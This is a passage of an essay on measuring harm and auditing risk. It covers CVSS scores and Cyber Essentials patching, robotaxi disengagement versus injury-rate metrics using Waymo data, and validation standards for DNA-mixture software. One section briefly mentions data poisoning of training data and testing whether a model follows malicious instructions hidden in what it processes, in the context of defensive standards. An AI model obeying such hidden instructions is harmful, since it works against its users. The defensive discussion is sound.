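base score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place (maximum 10)

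impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

C, I and A stand for confidentiality (whether an attacker can read data), integrity (whether they can change it) and availability (whether they can stop the software from working). Each is 0 for no effect, 0.22 for a low effect and 0.56 for a high one. Exploitability is higher the easier the flaw is to use, and reaches its maximum of about 3.89 if anyone on the internet can use the flaw without a password, special conditions or help from a victim.

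Two flaws can both be this easy to use but differ in impact. One lets an attacker crash a bakery's website, so A is 0.56, the impact is about 3.60 and the score is 7.5. The other leaks a few records that the attacker can't choose, so C is 0.22, the impact is about 1.41 and the score is 5.3. If those records come from an HIV clinic, the second flaw could do far more damage. To stay compliant, the bakery must install its fix within 14 days, but the clinic has to meet that deadline only if the software's maker rates the flaw as high risk or gives no rating.

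The base score doesn't account for what a particular machine does or whose data it holds. Organisations can adjust it for their own circumstances, but the Cyber Essentials rule uses the unadjusted version. Khlaaf (2023) similarly argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that such scores rate vulnerabilities and don't model the threats to a whole system. The scores are reasonable for deciding which updates to install first, but they are a poor way to estimate what a breach would cost.

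### When the attackers use AI

Most of the controls chosen more than a decade ago still seem to work so far, even though criminals now use AI to find and exploit flaws. In the NCSC's 2026 review, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: through applications exposed to the internet, phishing (messages that trick people into giving access), misuse of valid accounts, or remote-access services. AI had mainly made existing tactics faster and easier to repeat, and the agency's incident team had seen no new class of attack, according to Hinton.

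Even state-backed attackers mostly exploited known vulnerabilities in recent incidents, and according to the review, the tools to close the four routes already exist. The NCSC's *Why 'building strong foundations' has never mattered more* (2026) describes security fundamentals as still the best way to repel many of today's common attacks. That judgement deserves some weight because it comes from people who investigate attacks for a living, but it rests on the attacks the agency sees. The fundamentals also have to work every day on every machine, which a certificate can't guarantee.

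The 14-day rule is the part most likely to become outdated. The NCSC chose 14 days because a longer period would be a serious risk and a shorter one might not be practical. If attackers need 20 days to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, a firm that installs every fix on day 14 is safe from them. If AI cuts that to 2 days, the same firm is exposed for 12 days while still meeting the requirement. In an open letter summarised by DSIT (2026), ministers warned that AI tools can now find flaws and help generate attacks at a speed that was impossible a year earlier. The NCSC also expects a "patch wave", a rush of urgent updates as AI finds more flaws, which will make the 14-day deadline harder to meet.

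National incident totals can't show whether the scheme is keeping up. The number of "nationally significant" incidents that the NCSC handled fell from 204 to 80 in a year, while the number of certificates grew by about a fifth. But so few businesses hold certificates that the scheme could hardly have caused such a fall, and the NCSC warns that the count does not follow a simple trend from year to year.

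### Secure systems that cause harm

An AI product with a perfect security record can still cause many of the harms people worry about. Khlaaf explains that security aims to protect a system from the outside world, especially attackers, while safety aims to stop the system from harming the outside world. The hospital tool that ranked patients by predicted cost caused sicker Black patients to lose their places to healthier white ones. Flawless firewalls and up-to-date software would not have prevented this, because the harm did not depend on an attack.

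Safety and security overlap, because an attacker who tampers with a model can make it dangerous. Khlaaf therefore treats a security threat as one kind of hazard, and argues that a safety assessment can include threats more easily than a security assessment can cover every harm. Threat modelling starts from what an attacker might do to the system, so an auditor who uses it has little reason to ask what happens to patients when the system works as designed.

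Ordinary security controls also miss some ways of attacking AI. A vendor could earn a Cyber Essentials certificate for its laptops and cloud accounts without anyone examining where its model's training data came from. In 2025 ETSI, a European standards body, published a baseline for AI security with thirteen principles, based on a British code of practice. It covers familiar duties for developers, such as installing updates, as well as documenting their data and models, protecting them from theft and tampering, monitoring how the system behaves in use, and disposing of old data and models securely. These measures help against attacks such as data poisoning, in which somebody plants misleading examples in the training data. Testers can also check whether a model follows malicious instructions hidden in the material it processes.

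A developer who follows all thirteen principles has good reason to claim that the model is harder to steal or corrupt. The claim would be easier to audit if it specified the kind of attacker, as Cyber Essentials does. The developer could promise, for example, that an outsider with publicly known tools and an ordinary customer account cannot copy the model's parameters or alter its training data. An independent team could then try to do both. Even if the team failed, a hospital buying a diagnostic tool would still have to ask how many patients with the disease it misses.

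## Driverless cars, from counts of human takeovers to injury rates

Police, insurers and hospitals document many road crashes, so the records are better than for most of the harms in the earlier cases. Yet until April 2026, one of the main figures that California required companies testing driverless cars to report was how often the automated driving stopped and a human took over. Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, compares its cars' injury crashes with those of human drivers, a measure much closer to what passengers and pedestrians care about.

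### Counting takeovers

California counted a human takeover as a "disengagement" if the technology failed or safety required the test driver to take control immediately, according to the California State Assembly's legislative briefing *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies with testing permits had to report their disengagements and mileage every year. Cars in commercial service were exempt, so the reports excluded paid rides.

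The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which collected the reports, warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that they were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", but people still used them to compare companies. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, pointed out that Nuro had 244 disengagements in 157,561 miles in 2025, or one every 646 miles, and took this as a bad sign for a robotaxi that Nuro was developing with Uber and Lucid.

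Such comparisons can mislead. Suppose two firms each test their cars for 100,000 miles, and each firm's software makes 10 mistakes that would cause a crash if nobody stepped in. Firm A tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, while Firm B tells its drivers to wait as long as they safely can.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers that prevent a crash | 10 | 10 |
| Takeovers when the car would have been fine | 190 | 10 |
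| Disengagements reported | 200 | 20 |
| Miles per disengagement | 500 | 5,000 |

Firm B looks ten times safer, although its software is just as dangerous. If one of its drivers then takes over too late to stop the car hitting a cyclist, Firm B reports 19 disengagements instead of 20, so a collision that hurt someone improves its figure. Firm B could also improve its figure by testing on wide, empty suburban roads, where the software has less to deal with.

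Companies also had to decide which takeovers to report. In a 2016 filing with the state, Waymo said its drivers sometimes took control to make a ride more comfortable or to smooth traffic, and that the computer often handed over control when nothing had failed. The DMV later described the old rule as covering even precautionary and routine takeovers, which is broader than the definition in the legislative briefing. Two companies that read the rule differently could have reported different counts for identical driving.

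The counts could still be useful inside a company. If Firm A keeps its routes and its instructions to drivers the same, and its disengagements fall from 200 to 100, its software has probably improved.

### What California requires now

The California DMV dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The new rules took effect on 28 April 2026. The DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) and the legislative briefing list what companies now report.

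| Measure | What counts | Which cars |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Crashes that federal rules require companies to report | All |
| Miles driven | Total mileage | All |
| System failures | A human takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Mainly test cars with a human driver |
| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a human has to drive or retrieve it | Driverless test cars and commercial cars |
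| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 m/s² for half a second or more, where the speed limit is 35 mph or higher | Test cars |
| Police notices | An officer sees an apparent traffic violation | All, since July 2026 |

Immobilisations are probably the most useful addition to the new reports, which must state how long each car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. A stranded car can delay an ambulance without appearing in crash statistics. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and one emergency dispatcher's call to the company stayed on hold for 53 minutes.

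Hard braking is plausibly linked to harm, since 58% of the driverless car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. But braking hard to avoid hitting a child is the right response, and a company could lower its count of hard-braking events by making its cars brake later.

The system failure measure is an improvement because it leaves out most of Firm A's 190 unnecessary takeovers. Companies had asked for the measure, partly to avoid reporting routine takeovers. But it may also leave out some dangerous takeovers. For example, if the software works as designed but misjudges where a cyclist is going, a company might argue that nothing malfunctioned.

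California now also requires a minimum amount of testing before a company can apply to offer a commercial service. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), an ordinary car must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would only show that the injury crash rate is below about 60 per million miles. Waymo's estimate for human drivers is 3.77 per million miles, so the requirement can screen out very bad systems but can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver.

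### Finding a fair human benchmark

The alternative is to measure the harm itself:

injury crash rate = vehicles in crashes that injured someone ÷ millions of miles driven

A robotaxi company's injury rate is easy to calculate if the company publishes its mileage. Finding a human rate to compare it with is harder. To estimate the human rate, Waymo starts with police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways, because it doesn't yet have enough freeway miles for a comparison, and then makes two adjustments.

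The first adjustment is for where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers in a city have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown, for an average of 2.8. A robotaxi company that does 70% of its driving downtown has a rate of 3, which looks slightly worse than the human average. But human drivers with the same mix of streets would have a rate of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2, or 4.8, so the robotaxis are safer.

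The second adjustment is for unreported crashes. Federal researchers estimate that police never hear about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes, whereas robotaxi companies must report every crash in which anyone claims an injury. Analysts therefore divide the human rate from police records by 0.68. Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 crashes per million miles corresponds to about 2.56 in police records.

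The analyst also has to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash, but both drivers were in it. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so dividing human crashes by human mileage would make people look almost twice as safe as they are.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

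| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These rates imply that Waymo's cars were in about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 at the benchmark rate. The figures include crashes that were another driver's fault. They exclude crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police data also exclude untouched vehicles. If a robotaxi stopped suddenly and two other cars collided while avoiding it, the figures would not include that crash.

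The correction for unreported crashes is uncertain because it is a national estimate and reporting may vary between cities. But without any correction, the human rate would be 2.56 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

A second concern is that robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, only 32.3 million of them with passengers. Waymo answers that its figures also count injuries to pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag comparison is the best evidence here because it shows the same 82% reduction without any correction for unreported crashes.

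Miles driven without passengers matter more for the claim that Waymo has prevented 841 injury crashes. Waymo (2026) also uses that figure to estimate how many injuries it has prevented. It is based on the assumption that average human drivers would otherwise have driven all 271.3 million miles. But someone who takes a robotaxi instead of their own car replaces only the miles they ride, not the miles the robotaxi drives to pick them up. If the share of miles driven with passengers is the same everywhere as in California, passengers rode for about 142 million miles, on which human drivers would have had about 537 injury crashes. Subtracting Waymo's 182 injury crashes leaves about 355 prevented. The true number could be higher if passengers would have taken human-driven taxis, which also drive without passengers, or lower if they would have taken a train.

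The average also combines very different results for different kinds of crash. Compared with the benchmark, Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes, which made up about half of its total. The figures don't show which vehicle hit the other.

The human benchmark includes people driving old cars. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. Waymo's newer cars therefore explain little of the gap.

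### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, published its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, almost exactly Waymo's own figure, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police.

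To get the second figure, IIHS researchers read the companies' crash reports and judged that a reasonable person would have called the police for 64 of the crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. With only 64 crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone spans reductions of roughly 60% to 76%. The researchers' judgements could matter more, since the reduction would have been 37% if they had counted twice as many crashes.

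The reduction also varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers', though the sample was small. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that during the study period Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen.

IIHS did the analysis independently, but the crash reports and mileage came from Waymo. Companies have a strong legal reason to report crashes, because federal regulators can investigate them if they don't. No federal rule requires them to report mileage, and IIHS could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors because those companies had not published their mileage. California's new reporting rules should help fill this gap.

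### Too few miles to judge deaths

Even 271 million miles is too few to show much about deaths. In 2016, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, worked out how far driverless cars would have to go to match the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet with no deaths would need

n = 3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no worse. Waymo's total is just short of this, but the formula only works for a fleet with no deaths at all. Federal records for all companies since 2021 include two deaths. For a company with two deaths, whoever was at fault, the 3 in the formula becomes about 6.3 and the distance rises to 578 million miles.

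Waymo acknowledges that it can't yet compare deaths statistically, so it groups them with serious injuries. Its cars had 3 crashes in that category, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction is at least 85%. This is good evidence that the cars prevent severe crashes, but a fault that killed people without injuring many others could go unnoticed for a long time.

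These miles also come from several versions of the software. A new update could introduce a fault, and the miles that older versions drove safely would do little to rule that out.

### Warnings before a crash

Companies therefore need leading indicators, measures that can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, builds these into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. Each safety performance indicator is a measure with a threshold, tied to one of those claims. If the measure crosses the threshold, the company has reason to doubt the claim and must find out what went wrong.

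Suppose a company claims that its cars leave cyclists enough room. It could count how often a car passes within a metre of a cyclist and set a threshold of 1 in 10,000 passes. If its cars come that close 30 times in 100,000 passes, the rate is three times the threshold, and the company should fix the fault even if no cyclist has been hurt. Disengagement counts had no such claim or threshold, so nobody could say what number was too high.

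However, UL 4600 lets developers choose most of their own indicators and thresholds, much as Facebook's managers wrote the criteria for its privacy assessments. Someone also has to check that the indicator predicts harm, for example by testing whether cities with more close passes later have more injured cyclists. This would take a long time even for Waymo, because its cars had only 9 injury crashes with cyclists in all their driverless miles.

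California's new rules require a company to make a safety case before it can get a permit. They don't prescribe UL 4600 or any other single standard, and the company only has to describe how its evidence supports its argument, without submitting all of the evidence. The DMV reasons, correctly, that the full evidence may be highly technical and voluminous. But without all of it, the agency will find it harder to notice when a confident claim is based on a weak test.

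### The freeway closures

On 11 November 2026 California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and that a separate incident on Highway 280 involved highway patrol vehicles. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* mentions a viral video of a Waymo trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. The DMV called the repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". The entries had continued despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's fixes after similar incidents in May.

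Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries (Fortune, November 2026). The closures were therefore a hazard that had not yet caused harm, so an injury rate could not have detected them.

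Even if people had been hurt, the problem probably would not have shown up in an average injury rate. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles, 10,000 of them near freeway closures, and has 100 injury crashes per million miles near closures and 0.67 per million miles elsewhere. That amounts to one injury crash near closures and about 67 elsewhere, so the overall rate is 0.68 per million miles instead of 0.67. This is still 82% below the human benchmark, although the rate near closures is about 150 times the rate elsewhere.

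None of this undermines Waymo's results on city streets, where its cars kept running. The DMV could treat city streets separately because its new rules let it restrict a company by road type, area, weather or time of day. Before April, its only formal options were to suspend or revoke a permit.

The restriction will stay until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, and a reasonable test would count closures instead of miles. If the cars met 3,000 varied closures and entered none, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but a fleet that meets 100 closures a day could still drive into one every ten days. To show that this happens less than once a year, Waymo would need about 110,000 encounters without entering a closure. It would have to run most of these in simulation and then show that the simulated closures resemble real ones.

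### A careful and competent driver

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles aimed at improving road safety overall and at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, rather than the average driver.

Requiring a self-driving car to be safer than a careful driver can be much stricter than requiring it to be safer than the average driver. Suppose careful drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles, and drunk or distracted drivers, who account for 5% of all miles, have 20. The average is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20, or 2.9. A self-driving car with a rate of 2.5 would be 14% safer than the average driver but 25% more dangerous than a careful one.

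Waymo's rate is low enough that its cars may well be safer than careful drivers too, but nobody can calculate this directly, because there is no reliable record of how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo instead uses simulations to compare its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the hazard. Regulators could use such a model as a test. If the model driver starts braking 0.75 seconds after a hazard appears and then slows at 7 m/s², it needs about 23 metres to stop from 30 mph, so a self-driving car at that speed would fail if it hit a pedestrian who stepped out 30 metres ahead. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping already uses a model of this kind.

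A braking model can't cover everything careful drivers do, such as understanding why two patrol cars are weaving slowly across a freeway. The British phrase resembles the test for careless driving, which courts apply to what a driver did on a particular occasion. A motorist who drives through a line of cones can't defend themselves by pointing to years without a crash. If the principles keep this meaning, a self-driving car could fall short of them by entering a closed lane, even with an excellent injury rate.

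The Act doesn't specify how to combine the two approaches, and it contains no crash rate or pass mark. In June 2025, the Department for Transport began gathering evidence on the principles, including how to interpret "careful and competent" and how to measure whether a vehicle meets that standard. It aims to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

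## Forensic DNA software tested against a published standard

American crime laboratories have had a published standard for testing their DNA software since 2020, and at least one federal court has treated compliance with it as a reason to admit the results. But a laboratory can arguably meet the standard without showing how often the software points to the wrong person when the laboratory's own staff use it.

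### What a likelihood ratio means

A swab from a gun or a door handle often picks up DNA from several people. Probabilistic genotyping software estimates how well such a mixture fits a suspect. An analyst usually has to tell the software how many people contributed, which is an estimate because nobody knows the true number. The software then compares two explanations and reports a likelihood ratio, for example:

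likelihood ratio = P(DNA results if they came from the suspect and one unknown person) ÷ P(DNA results if they came from two unknown people)

A ratio of 1,000 means that the results are 1,000 times more probable under the first explanation. It doesn't mean that the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the suspect's DNA is in the sample, because those odds also depend on the other evidence. If 10,000 other people in a town were just as likely as the suspect to have left the DNA, the calculation is:

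odds before the test × likelihood ratio = 1/10,000 × 1,000 = 1/10

The suspect is then still ten times more likely not to have left the DNA than to have left it. According to guidelines from SWGDAM (2025), a working group of forensic scientists mostly from government laboratories in the US and Canada, the ratio also does not show how the DNA got there or whether a crime took place.

SWGDAM's separate guidelines on reporting these ratios (2025) describe a check called Turing's rule. At most 1 in 1,000 unrelated people who did not contribute to a sample should get a ratio of 1,000 or more. This is because the ratio averages 1 across all such people if the software's model is right, and if more than 1 in 1,000 of them reached 1,000, they alone would push the average above 1. In the town of 10,000, up to ten innocent people could be expected to score as high as the suspect.

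A high ratio for someone who never touched the gun could help convict an innocent person. A ratio below 1 for someone who did leave DNA on it could wrongly exclude them, and the police may drop the right suspect. Nobody can count these harms directly, because the truth in a real case is usually unknown. Laboratories instead mix DNA from known people and check whether the software gives high ratios to the right people.

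### Five audits and a permissive reading

The American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS) Standards Board published the *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (ASB 018) in 2020. It requires a laboratory to test the software before using it on casework. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) treats these tests as audits and examines whether a poor test could meet the standard.

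Jin and colleagues collected every report they could find on forensic DNA software in a public repository run by crime laboratory directors. There were five, from New York City (two), Colorado, Palm Beach County and Maryland, dating from 2016 to 2024 and running to more than 280 pages. All concerned STRmix, a program that 91 American laboratories use, according to its makers. The researchers turned each mandatory sentence in the standard into a question, choosing the most permissive reading where the wording was ambiguous. They then looked in each report for a passage that could answer each question, and found that all five audits could pass.

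Next, they used the standard and AAFS's *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Standard 018, 1st Ed., 2020* to work out what the board seemed to want. According to the factsheet, a laboratory's studies must "establish the range of DNA profiles upon which the program may be used effectively". None of the five audits used the errors it observed to rule out any type of sample.

Such limits matter in court. Jin and colleagues cite two federal cases, from 2024 and 2025, in which judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had validated. So some laboratories do set usable limits. But in a 2023 Pennsylvania case, the court found that the software complied with the relevant standards, including those of the AAFS board, and concluded that this "weighs in favor of admissibility". If compliance doesn't require limits, a judge may be reassured by an audit that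 didn't check whether the laboratory had set any.

The study is stronger evidence about the standard than about laboratories. The researchers expected about 100 such reports to exist, so the five they examined may not be typical. Only Maryland's report claimed to comply with the standard, and three of the others predate it. A strict inspector might fail some of the reports. Two of the five researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this software, which gives them useful experience but perhaps also a settled view. These limitations don't affect the central finding that the standard's wording allows a weak audit.

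### The loose clauses

The table shows the clauses that leave the most room.

| Clause | What it requires | Least that complies, on the permissive reading | What the board seems to have wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.3 | "Address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision | Some part of the report deals with each | Measurements judged against specifications set in advance |
| 4.1.4 | Evaluate settings that users change from run to run | One experiment that changes one setting | A test of the software and the analyst together |
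| 4.1.5 | "Consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors | Some discussion of its effect on the software | Evidence of how analysts' mistakes affect results |
| 4.1.6 | Evaluate sample types and numbers in light of the intended use | A claim that the samples suit that use | Samples like those in the laboratory's own cases |
| Annex A | Perform "sufficient studies" of variability | Two samples that capture one source of variability | Enough repeated tests for a reliable measurement |

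Sensitivity here means that the software supports the presence of people who contributed DNA, and specificity means that it supports the absence of people who did not. Precision is how much the ratio varies when someone runs the same data again. "Accuracy" means only that the software's calculation matches one done by hand or with another program, which is narrower than a juror would expect. All five audits tested accuracy only on samples with one person's DNA, although the standard also lists simple two-person mixtures as suitable.

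The clauses set no pass mark, much like New York's rule for hiring audits, and they don't direct laboratories to set their own. In Maryland's tests, the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate reached 16%. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected", though it had not stated beforehand what it expected. New York's first audit described some false positives as "not a failure of STRmix".

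Jin and colleagues criticise this language, but the laboratories have a partial defence. Any ratio above 1 for an innocent person counts as one false positive, however high it is. Turing's rule allows for many ratios slightly above 1, and these are far less damaging than a ratio of a million would be. The laboratories could have made the defence convincing by comparing the number of high ratios with the number that Turing's rule allows.

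It is harder to defend testing the software without testing how analysts use it. In New York's 2021 audit, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and some true contributors got false negative results. When Palm Beach and Maryland tested sensitivity and specificity, they gave the software the correct number of contributors, which an analyst can't know in a real case. New York's report argued that a trained analyst would notice certain odd results and correct them. That may be right, but no experiment tested it. The argument is about how often a failure goes on to cause harm, which is a term in Srivastava's formula, and the laboratory had no figure for it.

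The standard also allows the developer to do much of the work. A memo at the start of Colorado's report records that ESR, the organisation behind STRmix, submitted the summary and data files. If ESR also ran the tests, the audit would not be independent in Birhane and colleagues' sense, and the people who operated the software may not have been the analysts who use it on casework.

### Rewriting one clause

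Clause 4.1.5 requires studies to "consider the effect of overestimating and underestimating the number of contributors". According to SWGDAM, overestimating can falsely support including an innocent person, while underestimating can falsely support excluding a real contributor.

The clause was worded through public consultation. In the first round, a commenter asked for an explicit requirement to test one and two contributors more than the laboratory thinks are present. The AAFS Standards Board accepted the comment and added language on the subject. In the next round, a commenter wrote that laboratories should have to test a range of numbers. The board changed "should consider" to "shall consider", so laboratories had to consider the range but did not have to test it.

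Laboratories could meet clause 4.1.5 in very different ways. One might take a single three-person mixture, run it as if two and then four people had contributed, and note that the ratio fell and then rose. Another might do this with 20 mixtures and report the average change. A third might give its analysts hundreds of mixtures without telling them how many people had contributed, and count how often their mistakes implicated or excluded the wrong person. All three could tell a judge that they had complied, but only the third would know its error rate.

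A stricter clause might read:

> The laboratory shall test mixtures of two, three and four people, both fresh and degraded, in which each person contributed at least 50 picograms of DNA. Its own analysts shall estimate the number of contributors without being told the true number, and run the software with that estimate. For each of the six types of mixture, the laboratory shall show with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of mixtures give the person who contributed least a ratio below 1, and that no more than 1 in 1,000 unrelated non-contributors get a ratio of 1,000 or more. It shall not report results for any type that fails.

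The 50 picograms and the 5% are illustrations, but the limit of 1 in 1,000 comes from Turing's rule. By the rule of three, a laboratory would need about 60 mixtures of each type without a false exclusion, or 360 in all. One false exclusion would raise the number needed for that type to about 95. New York's 2021 audit used 169 two-person mixtures, so testing this many would be a lot of work but not unreasonable. Maryland tested 17 five-person mixtures. Even if the software had handled all 17 correctly, the true failure rate for such mixtures could have been as high as 16%.

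The limit for non-contributors is easier to test, because a computer can generate thousands of DNA profiles and compare each with the same mixture. But the laboratory would still learn little about a fourth mixture from 100,000 comparisons with three others, so it should spread the comparisons over all its mixtures.

Results need a separate limit for relatives, because a suspect's brother shares much of the suspect's DNA and may get a high likelihood ratio far more often than a stranger would. Only the Colorado and Maryland audits included mixtures made specifically to test related contributors. A laboratory that hasn't run such a test could state that its results don't apply when a close relative is a plausible source.

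### The case for flexibility

The board had a reasonable argument for leaving out numbers. It told a commenter who asked for a minimum number of samples that the right number depends on the DNA test, the laboratory's settings and the kinds of samples it handles. One laboratory might test a few four-person mixtures, find them too difficult and decide not to interpret any. Another that plans to use such mixtures in court would need to test many more. A single minimum would waste the first laboratory's time and might be too low for the second.

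But the commenter had also offered an alternative: specifying how a laboratory must decide whether it has enough samples. The board responded only about the fixed minimum. It also rejected a request to require tests with relatives and various degrees of shared DNA, saying that more detail would be "overly proscriptive". Another commenter warned that laboratories could meet the standard with studies that were "wholly inadequate". The board called this comment non-actionable because it gave no specifics.

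The standard's flexibility can remove a criterion entirely, as it did for precision. An earlier draft made repeated runs the basis for "establishing an acceptable amount of variation". A commenter asked the board to restore those words and explain what was acceptable. The board marked the comment as accepted, but the published standard only recommends showing the range of values to expect. A laboratory can therefore report how much its results vary without deciding whether that variation is acceptable, as New York's first audit did in 2016. In that audit, repeated runs stayed within one order of magnitude, except for a four-person mixture. Within that range, a likelihood ratio could be 2,000 on one run and 15,000 on the next, which is the difference between "moderate" and "strong" support on SWGDAM's scale.

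Jin and colleagues answer that a standard can specify what laboratories must decide and leave the decisions to them. The board could require each laboratory to state which samples it intends to interpret and what performance it would accept, clearly enough that the software could fail. It need not require everyone to test five-person mixtures or use the same error threshold. The clause above would then leave the numbers blank, and each laboratory would fill them in before testing, as researchers do in a good medical trial. A laboratory could still choose a lax threshold, but a defence lawyer could read and challenge it. Jin and colleagues also want defence lawyers to help write such standards, because laboratories will prefer rules that fit what they already do.

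They suspect ASB 018 fits existing practice too well, since three of the five audits could comply with it before it existed. Other evidence suggests it requires at least some changes. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details* shows that a state laboratory adopted the standard only partially in October 2023 and took until May 2025 to implement it in full. The missing parts concerned documentation, including keeping results for outsiders to examine. Such documentation would make a weak audit easier to spot, but it would not make the tests stronger.

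### Official reviews and a new edition

Outsiders have had little data to examine. In a 2021 draft review, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, found "not enough publicly available data" for an independent assessment of how reliable DNA mixture interpretation is, including the use of this software (NIST's announcement). The final version, published in 2024, took account of 63 sets of comments and several newer studies. Jin and colleagues later found only five reports in the repository, which suggests that access is still poor.

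SWGDAM's 2025 reporting guidelines advise against one of the few limits that laboratories had set, which was to treat a range of ratios around 1 as uninformative. New York's 2021 audit, for example, used a range of 0.001 to 1,000. SWGDAM objects partly because a ratio below 1 may help the defence and a jury should hear about it. A ratio of 0.01 means the results are 100 times more probable if the suspect did not contribute, but a laboratory following New York's rule would have called it inconclusive.

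SWGDAM also objects that a zone based on the highest false result gets wider as the laboratory runs more comparisons. In its example, the highest ratio for any non-contributor was 85 after 10,000 comparisons and 270,000 after a million. An error rate, such as the share of non-contributors with ratios above 1,000, doesn't rise just because the laboratory runs more comparisons. However, the guidelines are only recommendations, and they cover how to report a ratio, not when the software is too unreliable to use.

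OSAC, which keeps a US register of forensic standards, announced in December 2025 that work would begin on a new version of ASB 018 (OSAC, 2025). The AAFS Standards Board still lists the 2020 version as the published edition, so a laboratory that claims compliance is saying that it has "addressed" accuracy and "considered" the number of contributors.

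## An eye-disease test with thresholds fixed in advance

A crime laboratory can comply with ASB 018 without deciding what result would count as a failure. The maker of IDx-DR, an AI system that detects eye disease in people with diabetes, had to set thresholds for acceptable accuracy before its main trial. In April 2018 IDx-DR became the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. Its maker has since renamed it LumineticsCore.

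Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. More than 24,000 Americans lose some of their vision to it each year. Treatment works best early, before patients notice anything wrong, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should. IDx-DR lets an ordinary doctor's office check for the disease.

### A narrow intended use

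The FDA authorises a medical device for a stated use. The agency's summary of its decision, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, limits the system to adults with diabetes who have never been diagnosed with retinopathy. The system checks only for "more than mild" retinopathy and works with only one camera, the Topcon NW400. The summary includes a warning to doctors not to rely on the system for glaucoma or any other disease.

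The American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018) reported that, if the photographs are good enough, the software recommends either referring the patient to an eye specialist or screening again in 12 months. The threshold between these two results matches a medical decision, because professional guidelines recommend a yearly check for people with mild retinopathy or none, and closer attention for anyone with a more severe form. The hospital tool that ranked patients by predicted cost had no such link between its target and what patients needed.

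### The trial in ten clinics

The main trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care practices in 2017 (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*). Existing staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training.

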